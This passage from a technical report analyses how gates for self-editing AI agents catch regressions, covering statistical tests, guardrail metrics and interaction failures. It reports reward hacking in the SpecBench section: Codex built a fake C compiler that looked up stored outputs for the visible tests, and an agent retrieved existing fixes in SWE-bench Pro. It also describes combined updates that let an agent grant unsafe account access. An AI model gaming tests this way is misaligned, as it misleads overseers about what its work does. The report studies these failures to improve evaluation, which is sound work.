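The same formula shows how much a clean result proves. After n tasks without harm, the upper 95% confidence bound on p is the value at which such a result would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean batch of 40 tasks rules out only rates above about 7.5% (the exact bound is 7.2%), and lowering the bound to 0.5% takes about 600 clean tasks.

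An increase in a harm that already occurs is even harder to detect. If the incumbent pays twice in 0.5% of requests and the candidate does so in 1%, the gate needs about 4,700 separate requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% significance test.

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent and represent real use. Running the same 40 requests ten times provides less evidence than running 400 different ones.

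An owner who knows what to look for needs far fewer tests. Suppose duplicates make up 1% of requests and the agent wrongly pays half of them, which gives the overall rate of 0.5%. If the owner writes five different duplicate requests and each has an independent 50% chance of exposing the fault, the chance of missing it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Testing with random requests would take about 700 of them to reach the same 3%.

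### The need to name the fault

The five tests are possible only because someone thought of double payments. Meta's test generator, ACH, also depends on people to decide which classes of fault to include. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports that ACH creates mutants, which are versions of the code with deliberate faults of a specific class, and then writes tests that detect them. This concentrates effort on faults that matter.

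The other methods also depend on people deciding what to check. A mutation tool can make only the changes its designers or users specify, and someone has to choose which subgroups to compare. Sampling real tasks at random removes the need to predict where a harm will occur, but a larger sample doesn't help if the scorer can't recognise the harm.

Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody listed in advance, and an owner can turn each one into a new test. Until then, even a perfect score on the existing tests gives no information about that problem. For example, a mutation score is the share of deliberate code edits that a test suite detects, excluding edits that don't change what the program does (equivalent mutants). An edit that only makes a coding agent's program unreadable is an equivalent mutant, so a test suite can score 100% without measuring readability.

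## Does checking each item and component separately prevent regressions?

A gate can compare the two versions on every test and set a separate limit for every metric, instead of only averaging its measurements. These checks catch many losses that an average hides, as long as the losses show up in at least one metric. They also reject many harmless changes, and researchers disagree about whether they lead to better systems in the end.

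### SAGE's three checks

SAGE is the gate that Wang and colleagues propose for loops that edit an agent's skill document. It runs the incumbent and the candidate on identical items and counts the wins w and the losses ℓ. It accepts a candidate that passes all of these checks:

- The discounted gain w − λℓ is above zero, where λ is at least 1. With λ = 2, each loss cancels two wins.
- The wins outweigh the losses by more than luck would explain, according to an exact one-sided binomial test.
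- The candidate breaks no more than a fraction τ of the items that the incumbent solves.

The binomial test uses only the m = w + ℓ items on which the versions differ. At the break-even point, where w = λℓ, a share q = λ/(1 + λ) of these items are wins. That share is a half if λ is 1 and two-thirds if λ is 2. The p-value is the probability of at least w wins in m independent draws that each have a probability q of being a win:

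p = Σ C(m, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, with the sum running from k = w to k = m.

SAGE requires p to be below a chosen level α. The sum has to start at w, because starting at w + 1 would give a candidate with one win and no losses a p-value of zero, as if the evidence were overwhelming.

Suppose λ is 1 and α is 0.05. Five wins and three losses give p = (56 + 28 + 8 + 1)/256, or about 0.36. A candidate no better than the incumbent would do at least that well more than a third of the time, so SAGE rejects the change. Eight wins and no losses give p = 1/256, or about 0.004, and pass. The earlier candidate with 9 wins and 8 losses has a p-value of 0.5 and fails. With a higher λ, even a candidate without losses needs more wins to pass. Eight wins and no losses still pass with λ = 2 (p ≈ 0.04) but fail with λ = 3 (p ≈ 0.10).

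The cap matters when there are many wins. A candidate with 20 wins and 3 losses passes the binomial test, with p ≈ 0.0002. But if the incumbent solved 80 items, the candidate has broken 3.75% of them, so a 3% cap would reject it.

The greedy rule is a special case of SAGE in which λ, α and τ are all 1. With stricter settings, SAGE accepts only candidates that the greedy rule would also accept against the same incumbent. But once the greedy rule accepts an edit that SAGE rejects, the two loops have different incumbents and the generator proposes different changes, so the edits in a whole SAGE run aren't necessarily a subset of those in the greedy run.

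### Fewer regressions in 19 of 20 settings

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with the greedy rule on five benchmarks, using DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6. The benchmarks cover mathematics (LiveMath), questions about documents (OfficeQA), spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench), household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld) and questions answered from search results (SearchQA). Both gates used the same optimiser, SkillOpt, and the same number of proposed edits. The regression rate is the share of already solved items that an accepted edit breaks. The table gives the range over the four models and the average difference in final score.

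| Benchmark | Regression rate, greedy rule | Regression rate, SAGE | Final score, SAGE minus greedy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 27.5–39.4% | 0% | +15.4 |
| OfficeQA | 38.7–45.6% | 0% | +12.8 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 13.5–20.2% | 0% | +2.6 |
| ALFWorld | 2.5–9.6% | 0–5.1% | +6.8 |
| SearchQA | 2.4–5.9% | 1.3–3.7% | +6.0 |

With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMath, for example, the regression rate fell from 36.5% to 0% and the final score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. SAGE's regression rate was lower in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and equal in the other.

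Wang and colleagues conclude that SAGE helps most where the greedy rule causes the most regressions. LiveMath and OfficeQA fit this, but SpreadsheetBench doesn't, because its scores hardly rose even though its regressions disappeared. With GLM-5.2 on SearchQA, the regression rate was 2.4% under both gates, yet SAGE's final score was 8.4 points higher, so fewer broken items per edit can't explain the difference.

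Some of the differences may also amount to very few questions. DeepSeek-V4's final scores on LiveMath, OfficeQA, SpreadsheetBench and SearchQA are all multiples of 1/82 under both gates. If each test set has 82 questions, SAGE led by 12 questions on LiveMath but only three on SpreadsheetBench and two on SearchQA.

### How many edits did the gate accept?

A regression rate of 0% means little without the number of accepted edits, because a gate that rejects every edit also scores 0%. Wang and colleagues don't report that number, the size of the validation set or any repeated runs. SAGE's regression rate is above zero in seven of the 20 settings, so it must have accepted at least one edit in each of those. In the other 13, it could have accepted no edits, or one or more that caused no regressions.

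The final scores don't settle the question, because the comparison leaves out the starting document's score. If SAGE had accepted no edits in some setting, its final score there would be the starting score, and the greedy rule's lower score would mean that the greedy edits had made the document worse. That is unlikely to explain all 13 settings, since SkillOpt had reported strong results with the greedy rule, but it could explain some.

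Hu and Tang did count acceptances. One rule they tested, McNemar's test at the 5% level, is the same as SAGE's binomial test with λ = 1. The table gives totals across 32 runs for each rule, in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. An edit counts as harmful if it lowered accuracy on the 600 held-out items.

| | Greedy, 16 items | McNemar, 16 items | Greedy, 64 items | McNemar, 64 items |
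|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted edits | 69 | 3 | 111 | 28 |
| Harmful accepted edits | 19 | 0 | 34 | 5 |
| Average held-out gain (points) | 7.2 | 2.0 | 9.3 | 7.7 |

With 16 items, the test accepted only three edits in 32 runs, none of them harmful. It needs at least five wins without a loss to reach significance, and few real improvements can achieve that on 16 items. With 64 items, it accepted a quarter as many edits as the greedy rule and about a seventh as many harmful ones, and it gave up less of the gain than it did with 16. The low regression rate from testing each edit separately is therefore of little use unless the selection set is reasonably large.

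### GUARD's penalty for harmed tasks

SAGE needs items with a yes-or-no result and does not measure how much each one changes. In GUARD, Zhang and colleagues use graded scores instead. Each task's score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of its checklist that the agent satisfied. The gate, called Soft-HURT, calculates a penalty by adding up the score drops on all tasks that got worse and dividing by the total number of tasks. It accepts a candidate only if the mean score rises by more than this penalty.

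Suppose a candidate is tested on ten tasks and raises two of them by 25 points each but lowers another by 20. The mean rises by (50 − 20)/10 = 3 points and the penalty is 20/10 = 2, so the candidate passes. If the loss were 30 points, the mean would rise by 2, the penalty would be 3, and the candidate would fail. Losses count once in the mean and again in the penalty, so total gains have to be more than twice total losses. For yes-or-no items, this rule is SAGE's first check with λ = 2.

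Soft-HURT has no significance test, but it can ignore small drops as noise, so many small losses can add up without being penalized. Suppose the penalty counts only drops of more than 5 points, and a candidate tested on ten tasks raises one by 50 points and lowers eight others by 5 each. The mean rises by 1 point and the penalty is zero, so the candidate passes, although its losses total 40 points. The gate can also limit the number of harmed tasks, which stops some candidates whose losses are spread across many tasks, but only if each loss is large enough to count.

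When a candidate fails only because it harmed a few tasks, GUARD may have the model repair it once by adding a condition that limits the new rule to the situations it was written for. The gate then scores the result again. This can save a useful but overly broad rule that SAGE would discard.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the recorded average never falls on a fixed set of tasks, but this is true of any gate that requires a gain, including the greedy rule. Soft-HURT also guarantees that in every accepted change, the drops large enough to count add up to less than the net gain. Both results apply to scores from GUARD's own reviewer, which can differ from the benchmark's official scores. On the memory benchmark PAST-BENCH, the reviewer and the official grading ranked the two versions in the same order in 82% of 169 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

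The paper reports that all 19 changes Soft-HURT accepted after test runs were "non-regressive" on held-out tasks, with 15 improvements and 4 ties. The comparison is with the empty harness the agent started from, so a change that made the agent worse than the incumbent but still better than at the start would count as non-regressive. On PAST-BENCH, where a single review by a language model replaced the test runs, the gate accepted all 24 candidates. The agent's official score there rose from 0.372 to 0.854, but the gate can't have caused that increase because it rejected nothing.

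Zhang and colleagues ran a more informative experiment in which they removed the gate, Soft-HURT. Over five groups of office tasks, the agent scored 65.8% with no changes to its harness, 66.5% with GUARD, and 56.1% with GUARD but no Soft-HURT. The changes accepted with the gate added less than a percentage point, so almost all of the gate's value there came from preventing damage. The experiment shows that these proposals needed some kind of gate, but it doesn't show how much better Soft-HURT is than the greedy rule.

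Abstaining also helped on a separate test with 43 calendar tasks. GUARD accepted a change in the first of three stages and none after that. It finished with 80.8%, compared with 71.9% for the unchanged agent. This was the best result from five configurations that the team ran on the same test tasks, so the average of the five, 77.1%, is a fairer estimate of what GUARD achieves.

### Guardrail metrics

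Companies that run online experiments have long needed to limit losses on particular metrics. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule that Spotify uses. A team names one or more success metrics, which it hopes to improve, and guardrail metrics, which must not fall by more than a set amount. If a change is meant to increase the time people spend on music, time spent on podcasts could be a guardrail, in case one grows at the other's expense. Spotify's rule recommends releasing a change only if

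- at least one success metric improves significantly,
- every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test,
- no metric shows a significant deterioration, and
- no check finds a fault in the experiment itself, such as an unexpected imbalance in the size of the groups.

A change passes a non-inferiority test only if there is evidence that any loss is smaller than a chosen margin. Under an ordinary test for deterioration, a change passes unless the data show a loss, so a harmful change can pass because the experiment was too small to detect the loss.

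Suppose a coding agent's documentation score has a margin of 0.04, and a candidate's measured score is 0.01 below the incumbent's. Whether the candidate passes depends on the standard error of that difference. The lower bound in the table is the one-sided 95% confidence bound.

| Standard error | Lower bound on the change | Significant deterioration? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.059 | No | No |
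| 0.01 | −0.026 | No | Yes |
| 0.005 | −0.018 | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the experiment is too small to rule out a loss of more than 0.04, so the guardrail blocks a change that a test for deterioration would let through. In the last row, the candidate is clearly worse, but by less than the margin. Schultzberg and colleagues run both tests on guardrail metrics because teams find it hard to choose a margin and may set it too wide. With both tests, a significant deterioration stops the change even if the loss is within the margin.

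### Harmless changes that fail

Adding guardrails makes it harder for a harmful change to pass, because a change has to pass every one. If a change really lowers one guardrail metric by its full margin or more, a test of that metric at the 5% level passes it at most 5% of the time, and adding guardrails can't raise that rate. The significance level therefore doesn't need to be corrected for the number of guardrails.

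Requiring a change to pass every guardrail test can reject most harmless changes. Suppose each test has 80% power, meaning it passes a change with no effect on its metric 80% of the time. With ten independent guardrails, a change that affects none of the metrics has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of passing all ten.

Schultzberg and colleagues correct this by making each test more powerful. To keep the overall chance of missing a good change below β with G guardrails, they design every test for a miss rate of β/(G + 1), where the extra 1 is for the success metrics. With ten guardrails and β = 0.2, each test needs a power of about 98% instead of 80%, which takes about 2.3 times as many users at the 5% level. In a simulation with five independent success metrics and five independent guardrails, good changes passed the full rule 26% of the time without the correction and 86% with it. The problem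 is smaller when metrics are correlated, because harmless changes then tend to pass or fail several tests together.

Requiring a strict check on every component can give a team a reason to leave some components out. Schultzberg and colleagues report that teams hesitate to add some metrics as guardrails because the experiment would need too many users. If a team omits a metric, the gate can't detect a loss on it.

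Individual tests of AI agents have the same problem, because the agents' results vary between runs. Suppose an agent passes each of 80 tasks 98% of the time. A gate that allows no losses would reject a harmless edit about 80% of the time, since the chance of passing all 80 tasks is 0.98⁸⁰, or about 0.20. SAGE's cap and Soft-HURT's noise allowance exist to avoid this, but any allowance for noise also lets through some real losses.

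### Permitted losses that add up

Limiting the loss from each change doesn't limit the total loss. Suppose a gate allows the coding agent's documentation score to fall by at most 0.04 per change, measured against the current incumbent. If the score starts at 0.80, five changes that each lower it by 0.04 bring it to 0.60, although none of them broke the rule.

The aggregate score can rise throughout. Suppose every change also raises the share of bugs fixed by 0.03, and the weights are still 1/2 for bugs fixed and 1/4 each for documentation and finishing on time. Each change then adds 0.015 − 0.01 = 0.005 to the aggregate. After five changes, the aggregate has risen from 0.80 to 0.825, even though the documentation score has fallen by a quarter.

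SAGE's cap has the same weakness, because it covers only items that the current incumbent solves. Once an accepted edit breaks an item, the cap no longer protects it. Suppose the selection set has 200 items, the incumbent solves 80, λ is 1, α is 0.05 and the cap is 5%. An edit with 12 wins and 4 losses passes, with p ≈ 0.04. After five such edits the agent solves 120 items, but it may have lost 20 of the 80 it solved at the start. An owner whose users depend on those 20 would see only a rising score and a list of accepted edits.

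Regulators of medical devices have studied a related problem called "bio-creep". The US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update approved machine-learning software if each update passed a test. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated several policies for approving such updates. Performance regularly crept downwards under policies that did not control the overall error rate. Two policies that did control it limited the decline and still approved most of the useful updates. Mistaken approvals contributed to the decline in these simulations, and they can accumulate even if the rule permits no loss in performance.

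Comparing every candidate with a fixed reference version, as well as with the incumbent, prevents the permitted losses from adding up. The reference is an old version, such as the one that a person last reviewed. With a reference score of 0.80 and a margin of 0.04, the documentation score cannot fall below 0.76, however many changes the loop accepts. The comparison with the incumbent is still necessary because, if the documentation score had risen to 0.90, a gate that used only the old reference would allow a drop of 0.14 in one step.

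Even with a fixed reference, measurement error can let a worse candidate pass. If a loop tests 20 candidates that are all worse than the reference by the full margin, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Methods that control errors over a whole sequence of tests address this, but *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that their guarantees hold only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. If the shop's customers start sending different kinds of refund request, a gate may keep approving updates by a standard that no longer fits those requests.

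### Do stricter gates produce better systems?

Wang and colleagues report that SAGE had the best final score in all 20 settings, by an average of 8.7 points. Hu and Tang, whose study differs from theirs in almost every respect, found that none of the stricter rules they tested reliably beat the greedy rule over whole runs.

| | Wang and colleagues | Hu and Tang (main study) |
|---|---|---|
| What the loop edits | An agent's skill document | A one-sentence instruction |
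| Models | Four recent open models | Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters |
| Stricter rules | Extra weight on losses, binomial test and cap, with tuned settings | McNemar's test at 5%, a Bayes gate and select-then-confirm |
| Selection items | Not reported | 16 or 64 for the stricter rules |
| Repetitions per setting | Not reported | 8 |
| Plan fixed before the runs | Not reported | Yes |

Random variation could explain individual results, but SAGE's lead in all 20 comparisons probably has a systematic cause. In Hu and Tang's greedy loops with 16 items on TREC, the standard deviation of the final gain between repetitions was about 8 points for the smaller model and 2 points for the larger one. If SkillOpt's runs vary as much as the smaller model's did, a difference of 10 or 15 points in one setting is not surprising. But if neither gate were better and the comparisons were independent,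 SAGE would have only about one chance in a million of coming first in all 20.

Tuning is one possibility. Wang and colleagues chose λ, α and τ using held-out data separate from the final test questions, while the greedy rule has no settings to choose. If the team ran the loop with several settings and kept the best, SAGE had several attempts in each comparison to the greedy rule's one. The greedy rule is one of SAGE's possible settings, so a search that included it could never do worse than the greedy rule on the tuning data. The paper doesn't describe the search in enough detail to show how large this advantage was.

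The rules also differ. Wang and colleagues tested a version of SAGE that dropped the binomial test and judged edits only by the item-by-item comparison. That version accounted for 6.2 of the 8.7 points, and the binomial test added the other 2.5. Hu and Tang tested no rule that counts a loss more heavily than a win or caps the share of broken items. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the item-by-item comparison, which seems to have helped SAGE most.

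These results do count against the idea that guarding against noise generally brings gains as large as 8.7 points. For the Bayes gate with 16 items, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference from the greedy rule runs from 4.3 points below it to 0.1 above, so a benefit of 8.7 points in those settings is well outside the interval. Gao and colleagues also found only small differences in average final scores when they compared TRUST and PACE with the greedy rule.

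The starting point may matter more than the choice of test, because a strict gate sacrifices the most progress when there are large improvements to reject. On TREC, where the greedy rule gained 14 to 20 points with small selection sets, McNemar's test always ended with a lower score. On GSM8K, where there was little to gain, McNemar's test with 64 items gained 2.7 points while the greedy rule lost 1.1, although eight repetitions are too few to be sure of the difference. When Hu and Tang started from a competent instruction for TREC, only 5% of the rewrites were improvements. A strict gate should help most in that situation, but they ran those loops only with the greedy rule.

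An experiment could separate these explanations by running SAGE's checks one at a time, with the same settings for every task, several repetitions and a competent starting document. The results would also have to include the starting score and the number of accepted edits. Until someone does this, the evidence that a strict gate keeps harmful edits out is better than the evidence that it raises the final score. A strict gate is most attractive when the system already works well and a regression would do more harm than a missed improvement.

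## Why can every component pass while the whole system fails?

Engineers often test the parts of a system one at a time. Two parts can each pass their tests and still fail together, which engineers call an interaction failure. This happens when the parts have different information, rely on conflicting assumptions or compete for a resource.

Suppose the shop's refund agent uses one tool to calculate refunds and another to pay them. A candidate change makes the calculator return cents instead of dollars and updates the calculator's tests to match. The payment tool's tests still supply dollars. Both sets of tests pass, and the shop pays $2,000 for a $20 refund.

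*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes three levels at which two individually correct changes can conflict. In a textual conflict, the merging software can't combine the edits and stops with a warning. In a build conflict, the merge succeeds but the combined program doesn't compile. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles, but the two changes rely on contradictory assumptions. The mix-up between cents and dollars is a semantic conflict, so only a test that runs both tools together would reveal it.

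AI agents working on the same program can cause such conflicts. In an example from *CooperBench* (2026), two agents' changes merged without a warning, but one agent's rewrite of a class had overwritten functions the other had added. The program then stopped with an error when it tried to import one of the missing functions. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents each wrote half of a class, but one stored the students as a list and the other as a dictionary. A third agent, given a report of the conflicts but not the full specification, merged the halves, and the result passed only 2 of 31 tests.

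Conflicts over resources can be harder to reproduce. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) cites the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, whose critical processes locked up after a complex series of events because a low-priority process was holding a resource that a high-priority one needed.

### The number of combinations

A program with 20 features needs 20 tests to check each feature once, but it has 190 pairs of features (20 × 19/2) and 1,140 triples (20 × 19 × 18/6). A 21st feature needs only one more single-feature test, but it adds 20 pairs and 190 triples.

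Rare conflicts between components become likely when there are many pairs. A system of 20 components has 190 pairs. If each pair has an independent 1% chance of conflicting, the chance of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 85%. All 20 components could still pass their separate tests when a pair conflicts.

A gate that runs the whole system tests some of these interactions, because a task that uses several features tests them together. The tasks in the selection set determine how many interactions the gate covers.

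### Programs that pass feature by feature

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how well AI-written programs cope when a test combines features that the agent had tested separately. The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, an agent receives a specification, some starter code and visible tests that each check one feature. It writes a program, runs the visible tests and revises its work. The researchers then run held-out tests that combine the same features, and calculate the gap:

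Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

One task is to build a SQL database. The visible tests separately check selecting data (SELECT), combining tables (JOIN), grouping rows (GROUP BY) and filtering the groups (HAVING). A held-out test might join an employees table to a departments table, group the result by a column from the departments table, and filter the groups. The agent is told in the specification to expect such combinations, and the reference program for each task passes both the visible and the held-out tests.

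All the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores, which a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points (the abstract gives 28) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

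The researchers attribute the trend to the number of interactions, which grows much faster than the number of features. Some of the trend could also come from features that the visible tests barely covered. Long tasks averaged 54 visible tests and short ones 53, although the reference programs for the long tasks were nine times as long, so the tests checked a smaller share of each long program.

### More search did not close the gap

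The study compared three ways of searching for a better program. Linear repeatedly revises one program. Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the best visible score, much like the greedy rule. AIDE explores several branches and builds on the highest-scoring version.

With the agent Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points under all three methods. No method was consistently best for the other agents. For example, Codex got its best held-out score with AIDE, but OpenCode had its largest gap with the same method.

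More search steps didn't reliably help either. The typical gap never disappeared, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps. The most severe gaps often grew too. A longer search gives the agent more chances to fix real faults, but also to find a program that does well only on the visible tests.

An earlier study by the same team, printed as an appendix, found a similar pattern in 43 GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. Agents tried to make each kernel faster in isolation, and the researchers measured whether the revised kernel sped up the training of a whole AI model. The share of tasks with a gain in isolation was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a gain in training after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100.

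### Isolated features and a memorised compiler

SpecBench calls its most common failure feature isolation. On the SQL task, agents often wrote separate code for each command, with no shared record of the columns in use. The code for GROUP BY then couldn't find a column that JOIN had just added. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

In another case, Codex cheated outright when asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and returned the stored answer. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

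Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. AIDE chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, and any gate that compared the two on those tests would have done the same.

### Gaming or inability?

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores as reward hacking, because a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. But an agent may also fail the held-out tests because it can't write a program that passes them. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones despite similar visible scores, as one would expect if combining features is hard. This trend doesn't rule out gaming, since weaker models may take shortcuts more often when the real solution is beyond them. But the researchers found that deliberate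 exploits were rare, and they write that feature isolation "is not the agent deliberately reward hacking".

Some gap between pass rates on single-feature tests and combined tests would appear even without gaming or interaction failures, because a test that combines features has more ways to fail. Suppose a program handles each use of a feature correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would pass 95% of single-feature tests but only about 77% (0.95⁵) of tests that combine five features, a gap of about 18 points.

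The researchers also showed the agents some tests that combined features. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could handle more combinations than they had at first. That task has only 11 held-out tests, however, so each counts for about 9 points. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the combinations in these other tasks were difficult, which supports the idea that the agents failed partly from inability.

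A compiler that Claude had written under human supervision, with a different set of tests, also did worse on SpecBench's held-out tests, though nobody had optimised it for SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. The held-out score was lower mainly because the compiler accepted invalid programs, and the tests used in its development had checked only valid ones. This gap came from missing coverage, not from features that failed in combination.

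Hidden tests can also require something the instructions never mentioned, as OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Pro. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues say their held-out tests add no requirements. The reference programs show that the tests can be passed, but not that the specification implies every one of them.

SpecBench can't fully separate memorising the visible tests from building features that don't work together. The visible tests check single features, while the held-out tests are hidden and check features in combination, so either problem could make a program fail them. Adding hidden tests of single features would help distinguish the two. A program that had memorised the visible tests would fail the hidden single-feature tests, while one whose features worked only separately would pass them and fail only the combined tests.

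Researchers could also give the same agents the specification without any visible tests. If the held-out scores were just as low, optimising for the visible tests would not be the cause. If they were higher, it would be a likely cause. The agents would also lose useful feedback, which could hide some of the effect.

Reading the agents' code and transcripts gives more direct evidence of gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge was very good at detecting clear cases of reward hacking, and that held-out tests added little. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had an AI agent examine transcripts from SWE-bench Pro and reported that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. Since a strong model can game a test often, SpecBench's smaller gaps for strong models don't show that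 they game less.

SpecBench's four researchers all work at Weco AI, and three of them helped develop AIDE. The results don't consistently favour AIDE, which chose the memorised compiler, but the company has an interest in how people compare search methods.

### Safe updates that become unsafe together

Interactions between updates can also make an agent unsafe. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a compositional safety failure as unsafe behaviour that appears only when several updates are active together, even though each update by itself is safe and leaves the agent useful. For example, suppose an agent lets everyone in an authorised group use the bank accounts in its memory. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to the memory. Bob can use the new account only when both updates are active.

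The team took updates to memory, prompts, skills and tools from published methods for improving agents, including GEPA for prompts. No attacker had designed the updates. For each request and pair of updates, the team ran the agent four times: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. A case was eligible only if the original agent was safe and each update alone was safe and useful. If the agent did something unsafe with both updates, the team checked its tool calls and other records for evidence that the combination caused it.

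For three updates, there are eight versions to run. The team counted a failure only if the other seven versions were all acceptable.

| Benchmark | Failures from two updates | Failures from three updates |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few eligible cases |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

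These rates show that such failures happen, but not how common they are in practice, which the team did not set out to estimate. The 157 AgentDojo cases are far from independent, because they all came from 60 versions of one banking request and a pool of 11 updates, and every pair included the same new tool.

A few failures could also be due to chance. If an agent misbehaved at random in 2% of its runs, about 2% of eligible cases would look like compositional failures, because their earlier runs only had to be clean once. Checking the agent's records reduces this risk, but the paper reports no repeated runs.

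Testing the whole harness after every update won't catch the problem if no test activates the dangerous combination. A gate could run an agent with both the new group member and the new account, but the agent would pass unless some task had Bob ask for that account. On AgentDojo, a method that retests the whole harness left 6 of the 22 failures.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose checking combinations of updates while the agent is running. Their monitor keeps a map of updates that might interact and checks a combination before an action in which all its updates are active. With this monitor, 2 of the 22 failures remained and each task took 32.5 seconds longer. Checking every action left 1 failure and added 103.9 seconds per task. Both methods used the benchmark's own safety criterion to judge actions, so an owner without an equally reliable criterion would probably get worse results.

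### Skills that interfere with each other

Additions that are useful individually can also make an agent less capable when it has to use them together. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that writes down skills after each round of tasks. The paper's acceptance test first compares the agent with and without each new skill. It then builds the final set one skill at a time, adding a skill only if the whole set scores higher with it.

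With both steps, the agent kept 37 skills and solved 72% of 50 tasks. Without the second step, it kept 58 skills and solved 64%. All the skills had passed the individual checks, so the lower score suggests that some of them interfered with each other. But the difference is only four tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals in the study's main results were about 30 points wide. The agent had also learned its skills from the same 50 tasks.

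If a gate compares two candidates separately with the same incumbent and accepts both, the version that goes into use combines two changes that the gate never tested together. Testing the second candidate on top of the first, or testing both together before release, checks that combination on the tasks in the selection set.

### Testing every pair with a few cases

Combinatorial testing makes it possible to test all pairs without a separate test for each. Suppose an agent has three updates, A, B and C, which can each be on or off. There are eight possible versions, but these four cover every pair in every combination of on and off:

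- no updates
- A and B
- A and C
- B and C

A set of tests like this is called a covering array. For 20 features that can be on or off, eight well-chosen tests cover all 190 pairs. The larger the system, the more tests this saves. *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (2023) covers all pairs of 507 on/off security rules with 20 configurations.

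When a candidate adds an on/off feature, a loop can extend its tests by adding only two. The first turns the new feature on with all the others on, and the second turns it on with all the others off. Together with the existing tests, these cover every pair of settings that includes the new feature.

Covering arrays are useful because it takes only a few conditions to trigger most known software faults. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is high and the time is 20 minutes, it takes two conditions to trigger the fault. Kuhn and colleagues reviewed 109 medical device recalls with records detailed enough to count the conditions. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the faults, and none took more than four conditions to trigger. In an early web browser and server, one or two conditions triggered over 70% of the failures, and none took more than six.

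Testing every pair of input values can still miss faults. In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, such tests revealed over 80% of some kinds of fault but only about half of others. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) cites estimates that testing pairs detects about half of all software faults and testing combinations of six detects over 99%. Larger combinations require many more tests. For 20 inputs with ten possible values each, Kuhn and colleagues report that 180 tests can cover all pairs, but estimate that covering all groups of four could take 20,000.

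The evidence for an upper limit of six is also incomplete. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and the most complicated failures may be the hardest to document. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a web page from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, calls the data "certainly not conclusive". Faults that survive earlier testing may need more conditions to trigger them, because testing tends to remove the easily triggered ones first, as a tutorial from SBA Research (2019) points out.

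### What covering arrays leave out

A covering array includes only the factors and values that someone has listed. Ten values of a setting are easy to list, but a prompt can vary in countless ways. Testers can divide the possible prompts into groups and try one from each, but this works only if the prompts in a group behave alike.

A test can include two features without making them interact in the way that causes the fault. In the SQL example, a query with JOIN and GROUP BY might pass because it groups rows by a column from the original table, while one that groups them by a column from the joined table would fail. The list of factors would have to include which table the column came from.

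Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on the order of events. This is a serious limit for agents, because the same two actions can be safe in one order and unsafe in the other. For example, if an agent makes a payment before checking the customer's account balance, it may discover too late that there was not enough money.

Each test also needs a way to tell whether the result is correct, which a covering array doesn't provide. When a test fails, it may not be clear which combination caused it. A test with ten active features contains 45 pairs, so finding the cause usually takes more tests.

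The fault counts come from conventional software, where separate instructions check specific conditions. A language model reads its prompt, memory and tool descriptions together, and nobody has shown that its failures depend on as few factors. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found failures that occurred only when three updates were combined, which a test of all pairs can miss. They did not look for failures that needed four or more.

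## Can a change remove a safeguard without visible harm?

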